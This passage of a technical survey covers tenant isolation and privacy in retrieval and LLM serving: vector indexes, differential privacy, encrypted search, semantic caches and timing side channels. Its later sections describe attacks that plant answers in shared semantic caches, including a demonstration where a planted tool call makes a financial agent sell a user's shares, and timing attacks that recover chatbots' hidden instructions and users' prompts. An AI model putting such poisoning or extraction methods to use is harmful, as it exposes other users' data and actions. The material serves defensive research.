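### An index for each tenant or one with a filter

Separate indexes take more memory when tenants share documents. Jin and colleagues give an example in the 2024 version of Curator, with a graph index that links each embedding to 10 neighbours. If 5 tenants can access the same document, separate indexes store five copies of its embedding, and 50 links for it instead of 10. An embedding of 768 numbers takes about 3,000 bytes and 10 links take about 40, so the four extra copies add about 12,000 bytes and the extra links add about 160.

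If only one tenant has access to a document, both arrangements store one embedding and 10 links. The extra storage therefore matters little for rival companies, which share few documents. It matters more inside a single company that treats each group as a tenant, because departments, managers and project teams have overlapping rights. Such a company could build one index for each set of people with identical rights, and a document that everyone in the set may read would need only one copy. But an employee who belongs to several sets would need a search in each of them.

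A shared index is also slower because its structure has to fit all tenants' documents at once. If the contractor's contracts are crowded into one region, a shared cluster index may put many of them in one large group, and the search has to compare the question with all of them. An index built only from the contractor's documents would divide that region more finely. In the photo collection that Jin and colleagues used, most tenants could see less than 5% of the items, so a filtered search spent much of its time on items it then rejected.

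Curator is designed to give each tenant a well-fitted index without duplicating the data. It divides the space of embeddings into regions, and those into smaller regions, to form a tree that all tenants share. Each tenant's index is a part of this tree that goes deeper where the tenant has more documents. At each branch, a Bloom filter, a compact record of a set's members, shows which tenants have documents below it. Where a tenant's part of the tree ends, Curator keeps a short list of that tenant's documents. Jin and colleagues report that Curator searched about as fast as separate indexes and used about as much memory as a shared index with a filter.

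This removes much of the performance argument for choosing between the two, but Curator still separates tenants only logically. It stores all tenants' embeddings in one structure and, as with Pinecone's namespaces, a program that passes the wrong tenant's name will search that tenant's documents.

### Adding noise to the search

A separate index can't protect a document from people who are allowed to search that index. Differential privacy addresses this case. For each query, the search adds a new random number to every document's similarity score, rather than adding noise once to the stored embeddings. It then picks the documents with the highest noisy scores. If the search added noise only after picking the documents, its choice would still reveal the true ranking.

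The guarantee compares two versions of an index that differ in one document. Because the noise is random, either version could produce the same results, but with different probabilities. For any set of results,

Pr(results from one version) ≤ e^ε × Pr(results from the other) + δ

The number ε (epsilon) limits how much the results can depend on the document. At ε = 0, the results are equally likely whether or not the document is there, so they reveal nothing about it. At ε = 1, they can be up to about 2.7 times as likely in one case as in the other. δ (delta) is a small allowance, such as one in a million, for exceeding this limit.

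Published designs usually set ε for each account, along with a maximum number of queries. Burnat (2026), in *Auditing Privacy in Multi-Tenant RAG under Account Collusion*, points out that accounts are cheap and that several people, or one person with several accounts, can pool their results. Random errors then average out. The average of N noisy measurements has an error √N times smaller than a single measurement, so k cooperating accounts see through the noise √k times better than one account. Their combined ε is about

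ε(k) ≈ √k × ε

With ε = 1 for each account, the formula gives a combined ε of 3.2 for 10 accounts, 4 for 16 and 7.1 for 50. Because ε is an exponent, a set of results at ε = 4 can be 55 times as likely with one version of the index as with the other, compared with 2.7 times for one account. The formula leaves out a smaller term, which by Burnat's sharpest analysis adds about 0.3 for 16 accounts and 0.9 for 50. To promise ε = 1 against any group of 16, a provider has to limit each account to ε = 0.25, which takes four times as much noise.

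Burnat tested the prediction by measuring how well pooled results distinguish an index that contains a certain document from one that doesn't, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is certainty. With ε = 4 for each account and direct access to the noisy scores, this measure rose from 0.531 for one account to 0.638 for 20, which is about √20 times as far from 0.5. Ordinary users see only the documents that the search returns. In a test with a million web passages, 20 accounts with this limited access reached only 0.539, even at the very weak privacy setting of ε = 16.

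Noise strong enough to produce the low figure probably also ruins the search. Similarity scores lie between −1 and 1, but for ε = 1 and 10,000 queries per account, Burnat's main formula requires noise with a typical size of about 3,600, and a tighter formula in the same paper requires about 530. A search with that much noise would return nearly random documents. Burnat's experiments measure leakage but not search quality, so they don't show whether any setting keeps the search useful.

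Accounts gain from cooperating only if they can search the same index. Accounts from other tenants learn nothing about the contractor's index while the access rule works. If the rule fails, for example because a misconfigured router sends everyone to the same index, the noise is the only protection left. In Burnat's test of such a failure, 20 outside accounts scored 0.810 and 20 inside accounts scored 0.811.

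### Auditing the noise

Customers can't see whether a provider adds the noise it promises. Burnat therefore proposes an audit that an outsider could do without seeing the documents. Before the audit period, the provider publishes cryptographic fingerprints of its embedding model, each tenant's index, the secret seed of its random noise, and its privacy settings. These settings include the largest group of cooperating accounts that the provider promises to withstand.

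For each query, the provider then produces a zero-knowledge proof, which convinces a checker that a statement is true without revealing anything else. The proof shows that the provider used the published model, took the noise from the committed seed, and added it before picking documents. It also shows that the search considered only documents from the asking tenant's index, so the audit would test the tenant rule too. The provider records each query in a log that it can't alter without detection and gives the user a signed receipt, so any missing entry can be detected.

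At the end, a program looks for groups of accounts that asked similar questions. The audit fails if the program finds a group larger than the provider promised to withstand. Otherwise, the auditor reports a pass and the value of ε for a group of the promised size.

Burnat estimates that a proof takes about 9 seconds to produce for an index of 100,000 documents and 88 seconds for a million, but only about 8 milliseconds to check. By checking about 1,400 proofs at random, an auditor would almost certainly catch a provider that broke the rules on 1% of its queries, but could easily miss a handful of bad ones. Sampling saves the auditor time, but the protocol still requires the provider to attach a proof to every query. All these times come from a model of the computation, not from a working system.

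The audit covers only the noisy search. The language model then receives the selected documents in full and may quote them, and the guarantee doesn't apply to what it writes. The value of ε also holds only if no real group is larger than the promised size. The group-detection program caught every group of 2 to 20 among 30 simulated accounts, but the members asked similar questions, and accounts that deliberately vary their questions can escape it. A provider can also pass the audit easily by promising to withstand only a "group" of one. Burnat acknowledges this and suggests that regulators or industry bodies set a minimum group size.

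### Searching embeddings that the host can't read

If the contractor keeps its contracts in-house and rents only the index, it may also want to protect the embeddings from the host. Disk encryption doesn't help, because the database decrypts the embeddings for every search. Some schemes encrypt embeddings so that the server can still compare distances. Others run the search in a trusted execution environment, or enclave, which is a protected part of a processor whose memory the machine's owner can't read.

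*Efficient Privacy-Preserving Range Filtered Approximate Nearest Neighbor Search* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2027; released August 2026) takes the first approach. The scheme handles searches that combine similarity with a numerical range, such as products that look like a photo and cost between $50 and $100. The data owner divides the prices into intervals, and the server stores a separate graph of encrypted embeddings for each interval. The user's software works out which intervals cover the request, so the server searches only those graphs and never checks an encrypted price. A fast encryption that roughly preserves distances is used to find candidates, and a slower, exact one is used to rank a short list of them.

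At 95% recall, the scheme answered at least 100 times as many queries per second as secure versions of three existing methods. The researchers built those versions themselves, and all of them spend time checking encrypted ranges. The comparison therefore measures how much time the design saves by avoiding those checks, but not how much encryption slows search compared with an unprotected system.

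In this scheme, the data owner gives keys to every authorized user and must trust them all, so it suits a single company renting a database better than rivals sharing one. Rivals would need different keys, and a server can't usefully compare embeddings encrypted with different keys, so each rival would in effect have its own index. The researchers don't claim a new security proof for the whole protocol, and they acknowledge that the host of such a scheme can learn which records a search touches and which of two records is closer to the query.

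### What the host learns from the records it returns

Zhang, He and colleagues (2026), in *More Than You Expect!*, show that this leftover information can be substantial. In their tests, the host saw only a meaningless but fixed identifier for each record a query returned, and couldn't read the embeddings, questions or documents. Queries tend to return records on the same subject together, so over many queries the identifiers form groups. The host can't tell what a group is about without outside knowledge, so the researchers assumed it knew the subjects of 1% of the records.

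| Data | Categories | Records, by random guess | Records, by the host | Queries, by the host |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News articles | 4 | 25.0% | 84.3% | 87.4% |
| Questions and answers from Yahoo | 10 | 10.0% | 64.9% | 63.6% |
| Medical exam questions | 21 | 4.7% | 47.0% | 52.5% |
| Photos | 100 | 1.0% | 27.8% | 20.3% |

The last two columns give the share of records and queries that the host categorized correctly after watching 2,000 queries. After 100 queries, it still labelled 80% of the news articles correctly. Each query returned 100 records, which is more than an assistant normally fetches for one question, and the host also knew the list of possible categories.

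The host labelled records much less accurately when it knew only how common each category was. It labelled 66.9% of the news articles and 36.1% of the Yahoo records correctly, but did worse on the medical questions and photos than if it had put every record in the largest category. The host never recovers any text, but if it already knew what a few of the contractor's files were about, it might learn which others concern legal disputes and when staff start consulting them.

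Zhang and colleagues repeated the test on Quiver, a real vector database that encrypts embeddings by scaling and slightly distorting them. At the strongest distortion they tried, users received only 69% to 77% of the correct records, while the host's accuracy on news articles barely fell, from 84.3% to 84.2%. Renaming every record once doesn't help either, because the same groups appear under the new names. In a simulation, regularly changing the names so that the host couldn't match old ones to new ones did reduce its accuracy, but the researchers call this an idealized test, not a defence ready for use.

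### Hiding which records a search touches

Oblivious search aims to hide the pattern that Zhang and colleagues exploited. It often uses oblivious RAM (ORAM), which stores records in encrypted blocks, reads decoys along with the block it needs, and later moves that block to a new random location. The host can't tell whether two reads fetched the same record or different ones. ORAM requires a lot of extra reading and writing.

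*ONYX* (Rathee, Watson and colleagues, 2026) reduces this overhead for large indexes on disk. Storing 20 million embeddings of 3 kilobytes each takes about 64 GB, which is cheaper to keep on disk than in an enclave's memory. But the disk is outside the enclave, so the host sees every read. A disk can also handle only so many reads and so many bytes per second. Compass, the best earlier system, strained both limits because its search made a few large reads, which its ORAM then split into many small ones.

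Onyx's search mostly reads small blocks of links and compressed embeddings, and fetches full embeddings only for the best candidates. Its oblivious RAM (ORAM) arranges the blocks so that it needs fewer reads. The number of reads is the same for every query.

With one processor core, 4 GB of memory and a share of one disk, Onyx answered about 70 queries per second on the 20 million embeddings, at 12 milliseconds each, and found 90% of the ten closest matches. That equipment costs about $24 a month at Google's prices for a three-year commitment. Compass running in an enclave needed at least four cores and eight such disk shares to answer about 50 queries per second, at 160 milliseconds each. Across all the tests, Onyx cost 1.7 to 9.9 times less per query. Its files took up 2.0 to 2.7 times as much space as an unprotected index. All the speed comparisons are with other protected systems, so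 they don't show how much faster an unprotected disk search would be.

Rathee and colleagues also suggest Onyx for services that give each user a private index, which would protect users from one another and from the host. A million embeddings would need 8 MB of compressed data in memory instead of 640 MB. In the test on an index of that size, however, the whole system used about 170 MB, mostly for fixed overheads, so small tenants save much less memory.

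Some services need to hide only the query. *Efficient Privacy-Preserving High-Dimensional Approximate Nearest Neighbor Search* (Xu, Li and Wang, 2026) gives the example of a publisher that hosts its own technical manuals. The publisher knows what the manuals contain, but a customer who searches them with an unpublished incident report could reveal which product has failed. The paper's system, ObliSC, would therefore suit the contractor if the contractor were searching the software firm's own library of building regulations. It wouldn't protect the contractor's own documents, because it assumes that the provider can read the index.

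ObliSC runs in an enclave and follows the same steps for every question. It divides each embedding into eight parts and, for each part, reads a fixed number of groups of similar documents. It pads the groups with dummy entries to make them all the same size. Finally, it does a full comparison between the question and the documents that come up in the most parts.

On a million embeddings, the fastest version of ObliSC took 7.5 milliseconds, compared with 2.6 for the unprotected method it builds on. On 100 million, it took 116 milliseconds, compared with 84. These figures understate the slowdown, because that version used several processor threads per question, while the unprotected method used one. With one thread per question, ObliSC took 3.7 to 11 times as long as the unprotected method across the six datasets. It found fewer correct results on four datasets, by up to 6.3 percentage points,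 but more on the other two, by 0.2 and 6.4 points.

Both systems depend on the enclave. Onyx hides which parts of the disk a search reads but not which parts of memory, whereas ObliSC is designed to hide both. Rathee and colleagues also exclude attacks on the enclave itself from their threat model, including physical tampering and side channels through timing and processor caches. Another customer on the same machine, as in the attack on Google Cloud Run, could therefore still threaten an index that the host can't read.

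## When a semantic cache gives one customer another's answer

Encrypted search protects documents and embeddings from the company that hosts them, but a service must also keep each customer's generated answers separate. If it stores past answers in a semantic cache and reuses one for the wrong customer, that customer receives an answer based on someone else's contracts. The tenant filter on the search doesn't prevent this, because a cache hit skips the search.

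### From a question to a stored answer

A semantic cache finds the stored question whose embedding is closest to the new question's and reuses its answer if their similarity score passes a set threshold. Otherwise the service calls the model and stores the new answer with the question's embedding.

A semantic cache compares a new question with earlier questions, not with their stored answers. Xin and Abouelseoud (2026) point out in *Synchronous Verified Semantic Caching* that the score measures how similar two questions are, while correct reuse depends on whether the old answer fits the new question. Their example is "How do I pause my subscription?" and "How do I cancel my subscription?", which an embedding model scores as very similar but which need different answers.

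Suppose the similarity threshold is 0.90 and a question about pausing a subscription scores 0.93 against a cached question about cancelling one. The user who wants to pause then gets instructions for cancelling. Raising the threshold to 0.95 would prevent this false hit, but it would also reject some matches between questions that mean the same thing, such as two differently worded questions about whether dogs can eat honey. The service would then pay for a new answer each time.

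Suppose an employee of the building contractor asks "When does my contract end?" and the model finds the date in the contractor's documents. Later, someone at a rival firm types the same words. Identical texts have identical embeddings, so the similarity score is 1.0 and the cache returns the contractor's date. No threshold can separate the two questions, because they differ only in who is asking. The service has to store the asker's identity with each answer and check it separately from the similarity score.

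*Safety as Computation* (2026) proves that for any similarity threshold below 1, some pair of tenants' answers counts as a match even though one tenant has no right to the data behind the other's answer. In the proof's example, both answers read "Balance: $247.50", but the service read personal data to produce only one of them. Swapping two identical answers does little harm, so the contract question is the more worrying case. But the problem is general, because a similarity score contains no record of where an answer came from.

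A tenant label is not always a specific enough identity. It keeps the rival from seeing the contractor's date, but if the employee was asking about an employment contract, a colleague who asks the same question still gets the wrong person's date. A colleague could also get a manager's cached answer that draws on files the colleague may not open.

Follow-up questions cause a similar problem within a single conversation, because "And when does that one end?" is unclear without the earlier messages. In its ElastiCache documentation, AWS suggests embedding a summary of the recent conversation instead of only the last message. That makes matches more accurate, but two customers can have the same conversation, so one could still get the other's answer.

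### How often the match is wrong

Early tests showed that a high similarity score does not guarantee a correct answer. *InstCache* (2024) ran GPTCache, an open-source semantic cache, on English questions from a collection of chatbot conversations. GPTCache's hit rate was 22.00% at a similarity threshold of 0.90 and 17.68% at 0.95. *InstCache* then used a language model to judge whether the matched questions would have similar answers, and found that GPTCache's matches were not reliable.

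Xin and Abouelseoud measured the errors on about 210,000 requests from two datasets. One contains chatbot prompts and paraphrases of them, and the other contains short web searches. Each dataset has labels showing which questions can share an answer.

| Requests | Threshold | Answered from the cache | Wrong answers, as a share of all requests | Wrong answers, as a share of cached answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
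| Chatbot prompts | 0.80 | 99.7% | 11.4% | 11% |
| Chatbot prompts | 0.97 | 72.8% | 5.2% | 7% |
| Chatbot prompts | 0.99 | 36.1% | 2.7% | 7% |
| Web searches | 0.80 | 85.6% | 34.3% | 40% |
| Web searches | 0.97 | 28.1% | 4.7% | 17% |
| Web searches | 0.99 | 10.9% | 1.4% | 13% |

The last column shows the share of cached answers that were wrong. For chatbot prompts, raising the threshold from 0.97 to 0.99 halved the number of hits but didn't make the remaining ones more reliable. The overall error rate fell only because the cache answered fewer questions. The same threshold also gave very different results on the two sets, so a provider can't rely on a setting that worked for someone else.

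These error rates are rough. Xin and Abouelseoud had people check a sample of the labels and concluded that the rates are too high, because many labels for very similar questions are wrong. *Semantic Caches for LLM Web Services Leave Their Error Budget Unspent* (Cui, Ma and Tang, 2026) reports the opposite problem for the web searches, where the labels accept answers that human reviewers reject. Neither set of requests has tenants, so the rates measure wrong answers in general, not how often one customer gets another's data.

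### Methods that limit false hits

An operator can set an error budget, the largest acceptable share of requests that get a wrong answer from the cache, instead of guessing at a threshold. With a budget of 1% and 10,000 requests a day, the cache could give up to 100 wrong answers a day.

The semantic cache vCache learns a separate rule for reusing each stored answer. When a new question resembles a stored one but still goes to the model, vCache compares the model's answer with the stored answer and records whether reuse would have been correct. From these records it estimates how the chance of a correct answer rises with the similarity score, and it reuses the answer only as often as the error limit allows. The guarantee that errors stay within this limit assumes that the estimated curve has the right shape and that the mix of questions stays the same.

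The main drawback is that each stored answer needs at least four such records before vCache can reuse it. In Xin and Abouelseoud's tests, vCache kept errors far below the error budget but answered at most 3.6% of requests from the cache. Cui and colleagues got much higher rates for vCache. On chatbot prompts with a 1% budget, they measured 16.4%, compared with 1.2% in Xin and Abouelseoud's tests. One possible reason is that Xin and Abouelseoud's cache stored every request as a new entry, which spreads the records over many entries.

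Cui and colleagues' own system, Surplus, shares records among questions that mean the same thing. It ranks incoming questions by the risk of a wrong answer and answers the safest ones from the cache until the estimated errors reach the budget. It also audits a random share of would-be cache hits by sending them to the model anyway. For example, if it audits 5% of these and finds 3 wrong answers, it has probably served about 3 × 95/5 = 57 wrong answers among the rest. If errors exceed the budget, it becomes stricter.

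The tests used five streams of questions with error budgets of 0.5%, 1% and 2%. Surplus stayed within the budget in all 15 combinations, vCache in 14, and a fixed threshold of 0.97 in only 9. In the worst case, the fixed threshold's errors were about ten times the budget. With a 1% budget, Surplus answered 25.5% of the chatbot prompts and 6.9% of the web searches from the cache. A fixed threshold has much higher hit rates, but many of its extra hits are wrong.

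A second approach is to have another model check doubtful matches before the user sees them. Xin and Abouelseoud tested this on matches with scores between 0.80 and 0.97. A perfect checker would have raised the hit rate by 21 to 28 percentage points with no more errors than a fixed threshold. A small ready-made model gained 0.9 to 3.1 points on chatbot prompts, but on web searches it mostly did worse than adjusting the threshold. After they trained it on each dataset's own doubtful matches, it beat the fixed threshold in all 18 settings, by up to 6.9 points. Checking added about 9 to 19 milliseconds to the average request. On several years of customer-support messages, however, the training made the checker worse because the share of correct matches changed over time.

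Neither approach solves the problem of the two contracts. The checker in these tests never runs on the rival's question, because any score above 0.97 skips the check. If it did run, it would approve the cached answer, because "Your contract ends on 31 March" does answer "When does my contract end?" vCache and Surplus might detect that the date was wrong for the rival, if an earlier request of this kind had gone to the model. But they count this as one more error within the allowed rate, and 1% is a reasonable limit for unhelpful answers, not for disclosures of another company's data. Cui and colleagues leave caches shared by several tenants to future work.

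### Answers planted by another user

A shared cache can also carry information from an attacker to a victim. If it can return one user's answers to others, a malicious user can try to plant a harmful answer in it.

In *From Similarity to Vulnerability*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied an attacker with an ordinary account on a service whose users share a semantic cache. The attacker can send prompts and read replies, but can't edit the cache or see its embedding model or similarity threshold. The attack works because two texts can have similar embeddings but different meanings. The attacker writes a prompt that the cache will match to an innocent question others are likely to ask. The model answers the attacker's prompt, the cache stores the answer, and a later user who asks the innocent question gets that answer.

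The researchers tested the attack with 50 ordinary questions. On GPTCache, 87% of the questions matched the planted entry, and 81% got an answer that showed the attacker's influence. When the researchers planted ordinary prompts instead, none of the questions matched. The attack also worked on caches built with Amazon's Bedrock, where 81% matched, and Microsoft's Azure gateway, where 88% did. These results show that an attacker can easily cause a false match, but not that Amazon or Microsoft mixes its customers' answers. Whether answers mix depends on how each customer sets up the cache.

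The damage can be greater if the cache serves an AI agent, because a stored response may contain an action. When the cache stored tool calls, planted entries reduced the share of correct results from 87% to 3%. In a demonstration with a financial agent, a user asked for investment advice based on market news and got a planted response that sold 5,000 shares from the user's account.

Zhang and colleagues argue that semantic caches can't avoid this weakness. A cryptographic hash, which computers use to produce a short fingerprint of a text, changes completely if a single letter changes, so it is very hard to find two texts with the same fingerprint. A semantic cache needs the opposite property, because it saves money only if similar texts match. They add a lower bound on errors:

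share of hits that are wrong ≥ 1 − (share of questions the stored answer fits) / (share of questions that match it)

If an answer fits 2% of all questions but the cache returns it for 3%, at least a third of those hits are wrong. This bound is only arithmetic, and it applies to accidental false hits as much as to attacks. If an answer fits at least as many questions as the cache returns it for, the bound is zero or negative and therefore uninformative. The experiment is stronger evidence than the bound.

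Zhang and colleagues tried mixing a secret string into every question before computing its embedding, so that an attacker couldn't predict the result. This lowered the match rate by 21 percentage points at best, which still left it above 60%. The rule they consider a direct remedy is to match only within a user's own namespace, a separately labelled part of the cache:

hit(k, u) if some stored entry i has uᵢ = u and sim(k, kᵢ) ≥ τ

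Here k is the embedding of the new question, u is the user who asked it, kᵢ and uᵢ are the embedding and user stored with entry i, and τ is the threshold. Under this rule, a planted entry affects only the attacker. The rule also separates the two contracts, because the rival and the contractor are different users even though the embeddings are identical. It lowers the hit rate, since users can no longer reuse each other's answers. A namespace for each tenant would keep more of the savings, but a malicious employee could still plant answers for colleagues.

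*Similarity Is Not Validity* (2026) proposes a check that lets customers keep sharing a cache. Before the service returns a stored answer, it deletes parts of the stored question and compares what remains with the new one. If a shortened version is closer to the new question than the full one, the stored question probably contains something that doesn't belong there. The service rejects the hit only if a second check, on the answer, also fails. This defends against planted entries but can't detect the leak between the two contracts, because the full stored question already scores 1.0 against the new one and no deletion can bring it closer.

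### Two faults in Spring AI's cache

Spring AI, the Java framework whose filters let users read each other's data, also had two faults in its semantic cache, both involving the label that separates groups of cached answers.

Spring AI labels each stored answer with a hash of the system prompt, the application's standing instructions to the model, so an answer written under one set of instructions should never appear under another. Spring's *Semantic Cache Cross-Tenant Isolation Bypass via SHA-256 Truncation* (2026) reports that a flaw in this label, CVE-2026-59308, allowed answers to be shared across unrelated contexts. The title indicates that Spring AI kept only part of the 256-bit SHA-256 hash.

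Two different prompts are more likely to share a fingerprint when fingerprints are shorter. Among 200 different prompts, which form 19,900 pairs, the chance that at least one pair shares a 16-bit fingerprint (65,536 possible values) is about 26%. With 64 bits, it is about one in a quadrillion. Spring doesn't state how many bits the faulty version kept, so it is hard to judge how often the fault would have mixed up answers by accident.

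Wayde Shi of PayPal reported the fault, which affected only version 2.0.0. Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-59308* (2026) lists its severity as 4.2 out of 10, partly because an attacker would need an account and favourable conditions. OffSeq (2026), a security firm that tracks such flaws, had recorded no exploitation as of 19 November. Spring fixed the fault in version 2.0.1 and wrote in its advisory of 20 August that users who upgraded needed to do nothing more.

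That advice held for 104 days, until Spring disclosed CVE-2026-59417 on 2 December 2026. Torres (2026) reports in *Cross-User Information Disclosure and Cache Poisoning in Spring AI Redis Semantic Cache* that the label separated cached answers only by a hash of the system prompt, with no place for a user, session or tenant. Everyone who used an application with the same system prompt shared one pool of answers. A user who asked a question similar to someone else's could receive an answer containing that person's data, and an attacker could plant an answer for later users. Torres calls this a gap left over from the August fault, whose fix dealt only with separation by system prompt.

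A software firm with several hundred tenants would probably give them all the same system prompt, so even a perfect hash would have put them in one pool. If the firm included each tenant's name in the prompt, the August fix would have separated the tenants by accident, but not the employees within each one.

Answers stored through Spring AI's standard cache component also never expired, so an answer with personal data, or a planted one, could still reach users months later. Operators who upgrade would be wise to empty the old cache too, unless they have confirmed that the new version ignores entries without a user label.

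OffSeq's *CVE-2026-59417* (2026) gives the fault a critical severity score of 9.1. Unlike the August fault, it requires no account or special conditions, and it seriously affects both the secrecy and the integrity of the data. The score comes only from VMware, which also assigned the identifier. It describes the software's worst case, and an assistant open only to paying customers is less exposed than a public one. OffSeq lists no attacks or public exploit code, but warns that this doesn't prove the software is safe. Records would also be scarce if the leak happened by accident, since neither user would have done anything unusual.

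The fault affected all three maintained lines of Spring AI, and versions 1.0.11, 1.1.10, 2.0.2.1 and 2.0.3 fix it. Spring (2026) announced versions 2.0.3 and 2.1.0 on 20 November and noted that both fixed 13 security flaws. Users who installed 2.0.3 promptly were protected 12 days before the details became public.

### What the cache products document

Cache vendors' current documentation mostly gives the right advice. Redis, whose database many semantic caches use, recommends combining the similarity score with hard boundaries such as tenant, language, model version and safety flags. Its sample cache applies these boundaries inside the search query, so that an answer stored for one tenant can't be returned to another. Redis contrasts this with leaving the check to application code.

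As with Spring AI's search filters, this works only if users can't alter the tenant value, so it should come from a signed credential.

AWS describes how to separate cached conversations by individual user, not just by tenant, using tags (labels the database can filter on). The small open-source project fastapi-semcache includes both a tenant scope and the model's name when it looks for a match. The model's name matters because an application may expect a different style or quality of answer from each model.

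Redisson's cache for Spring AI stores each answer under a hash of its context, so whether it separates customers depends on what the application includes in that context. The two Spring AI faults show how easily this can go wrong. Microsoft's sample gateway configuration divides the cache by subscription, which doesn't separate a software firm's tenants if they all share one subscription.

Redisson's cache also returns the original question and the similarity score with each hit, so operators can check whether the threshold is too low. The score wouldn't show that a rival had received the contractor's date, because the two questions match perfectly. To catch that, operators would need to log who asked each question.

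## Reading cache hits from response times

A shared cache can leak information even if it never gives anyone a wrong answer, because replies that use the cache arrive sooner than those that don't. Someone who gets an unusually fast reply can infer that another person recently sent the same or similar text. How much they learn depends on the kind of cache.

### Why a hit is faster

A model must process the whole prompt before it writes the first word of its answer. With a prefix cache, it loads the KV states of the matching opening tokens from memory and computes only the rest. Song, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *The Early Bird Catches the Leak*, estimated the time saved for a model with 7 billion parameters on an NVIDIA A100. Computing one token takes about 14 billion operations, and the A100 can do at most 312 trillion per second. The stored states of one token take up about 524,000 bytes,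 and the A100 can read 1.5 trillion bytes per second.

time to compute one token ≈ (14 × 10⁹) / (312 × 10¹²) s ≈ 0.045 ms

time to load one token ≈ 524,000 / (1.5 × 10¹²) s ≈ 0.00035 ms

Loading is more than 100 times faster, but it saves less than 0.05 milliseconds per token, so a match on 1,000 tokens saves about 45 milliseconds on this model. The saving per token is about ten times as large on a model with 70 billion parameters. When Song and colleagues sent prompts of 200 to 2,000 tokens to live services, the first token typically arrived several hundred milliseconds sooner for cached prompts. The delay grew almost in proportion to prompt length for uncached prompts but hardly changed for cached ones.

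A semantic cache hit skips the model and comes back within milliseconds, while a new answer can take several seconds. In *InputSnatch*, Zheng, Han and colleagues (2024) distinguished semantic hits from misses without error in their tests.

### What a fast reply reveals

A prefix cache matches exact tokens from the start of the prompt, so a fast reply shows that someone already sent a text with exactly the same opening. A different first word prevents any match. Services also store prompts in blocks and ignore matches shorter than one block. Zheng and colleagues report that in 2024 a block was 128 tokens at OpenAI, 64 at DeepSeek and 16 in vLLM, a widely used program for running models.

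Many services cache only prompts of at least 1,024 tokens, but this does not necessarily protect short private messages, because a prompt usually starts with the application's standing instructions, which count towards the minimum. Sun, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *KeyPooling*, examined 17 public sets of instructions from the coding assistants Claude Code, Cursor and OpenCode. In each set, the part that stayed the same from one user to the next was between 1,559 and 8,794 tokens long, so it passed the minimum before the user had typed anything.

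A semantic cache matches questions by meaning, so the observer doesn't need the victim's wording. If a rival of the building contractor asks the shared assistant about ending a crane hire early and gets an instant reply, someone has probably asked something similar. The speed indicates that the service wrote the answer for an earlier question, and the stored answer the rival receives may reveal more. A semantic cache hit is less precise than a prefix match, because a question about a different hire contract may be similar enough to match.

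### Attacks on the researchers' own systems

Song and colleagues were the first to study timing leaks from semantic caches, and they also studied prefix caches. The results here come from the revised version of their paper. They ran most of the tests on their own server, with simulated victims.

Song and colleagues tried to recover a chatbot's hidden instructions through the prefix cache. The attacker could use the chatbot over a local network and had a large public collection of similar instructions. One measurement detected 88% of single-token matches, with false alarms on 10% of non-matches. Ten measurements raised detection to 99% and cut false alarms to 0.3%. For the full attack, they report a recovery accuracy of 89% per token, at about 111 requests for each recovered token. That figure is not the share of the instructions recovered. From the more successful half of 200 sets of instructions,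 they recovered about 12 tokens on average, and the longest recovered text was 81 tokens.

The semantic cache test used GPTCache. A simulated victim asked for help with a meeting about treating a named person for a certain illness, and the attacker tested whether anyone had sent a request linking that person to that illness. The attacker therefore had to know the type of request and already suspect the link. The attacker detected 81.4% of the true cases with one request and 95.4% with five.

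The false alarm rate depended on what the victim had asked. With five requests, the attacker got a false alarm in 15.2% of cases where the victim had named the same person with a different illness, 6.2% where the illness matched but not the person, and 0.5% where the question was unrelated. Across the mix of questions in the test, the rate was 5.6%. If one in a hundred tested questions were a match, about one hit in seven would be genuine. That share would be much higher for an attacker who already had good grounds for suspicion.

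Song and colleagues ran one attack through a live service. Following DeepSeek's guidelines, they built an application that summarizes documents with DeepSeek's public model. All its users shared one DeepSeek account, as the software firm's tenants might. The attacker had copies of 200 documents of roughly 12,000 to 24,000 tokens and wanted to know which ones another user had submitted. The attack detected 89% of the submitted documents and falsely flagged 5% of the others.

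Zheng and colleagues also tested both kinds of cache. They ran vLLM on their own servers behind a simulated medical consultation service, where patients fill in six fields such as age, illness and symptoms. The attacker knew the form and had about 16,000 records drawn from real conversations between patients and doctors. With no limit on time or requests, the best of four methods recovered the illness in 67.5% of cases and the whole form in 49%. Under limits typical of a commercial service (five minutes, 5,000 requests a minute and restricted memory), the best result for the illness fell only to 62%, but for the whole form it fell to 12.5%.

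The semantic cache stored questions sent to an imitation legal advice service. Using a public collection of legal questions, the attacker matched 43% of the cached questions about infringement cases and 100% of those in areas such as traffic accidents, with other areas falling in between. A match revealed what a question was about but not its wording.

In *I Know What You Asked*, presented at the NDSS security conference in February 2025, Wu, Zhang and colleagues described PromptPeek, an attack that doesn't depend on precise timing. To get the most out of its prefix cache, the serving program SGLang first handled the waiting requests that shared the longest opening with stored prompts. Another user's prompt could therefore change the order in which an attacker's requests came back, which was much easier to detect than a difference of a fraction of a millisecond.

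Wu and colleagues used one A100 processor and assumed that the attacker had a copy of the model the service was running. Counting partial recovery as success, the attack succeeded on average for 99% of prompts when the attacker knew the template that users filled in, 98% when the attacker knew the user's input but not the template, and 95% when the attacker knew neither. In the last case, it fully recovered 1,075 of 1,333 prompts, or 81%. Each took between about 1,500 and 4,800 requests on average, depending on the type of prompt.

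The most worrying case is when the attacker knows the template. In one example, the template asked for gender, age, weight and height, and Wu and colleagues recovered all four after 60 requests. A form with a few blanks is vulnerable because the attacker has to guess only the blanks, as with a standard letter in a deduplicated storage service.

### An audit of 17 live services

These attacks don't show whether real providers share caches between customers. In *Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs*, Gu, Li and colleagues (2025) designed a test for this that an outsider can run with only ordinary accounts. They applied it to 17 providers in September and early October 2024. They sent only random letters, so they never probed for other customers' prompts.

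The test compares two sets of response times. For the first, one account sends a random prompt, and a second account then sends a prompt with the same first 95%. If the accounts share a cache, the second reply should be fast. For the second set, an account sends a new random prompt, which can't be in any cache. The probability that two random prompts share their first 15 letters is about (1/52)^15, or less than one in 10^25, so accidental matches can be ignored.

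If there is no shared cache, both sets contain only misses and should look alike apart from chance. Gu and colleagues compared them with the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test. For any given time, say 0.4 seconds, one can work out the share of replies in each set that arrived by then. The test finds the time at which the first set is furthest ahead and calls that gap D. With 250 response times in each set, the chance of a gap at least this large without any caching is approximately

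p ≈ e^(−250 D²)

Gu and colleagues reported caching only if p was below one in 100 million, which requires D to be at least about 0.27. For example, 77% of the responses in the first set might have arrived by the time 50% of those in the second had. They used a slightly stricter threshold when they ran several versions of a test. These strict thresholds make false reports of caching very unlikely.

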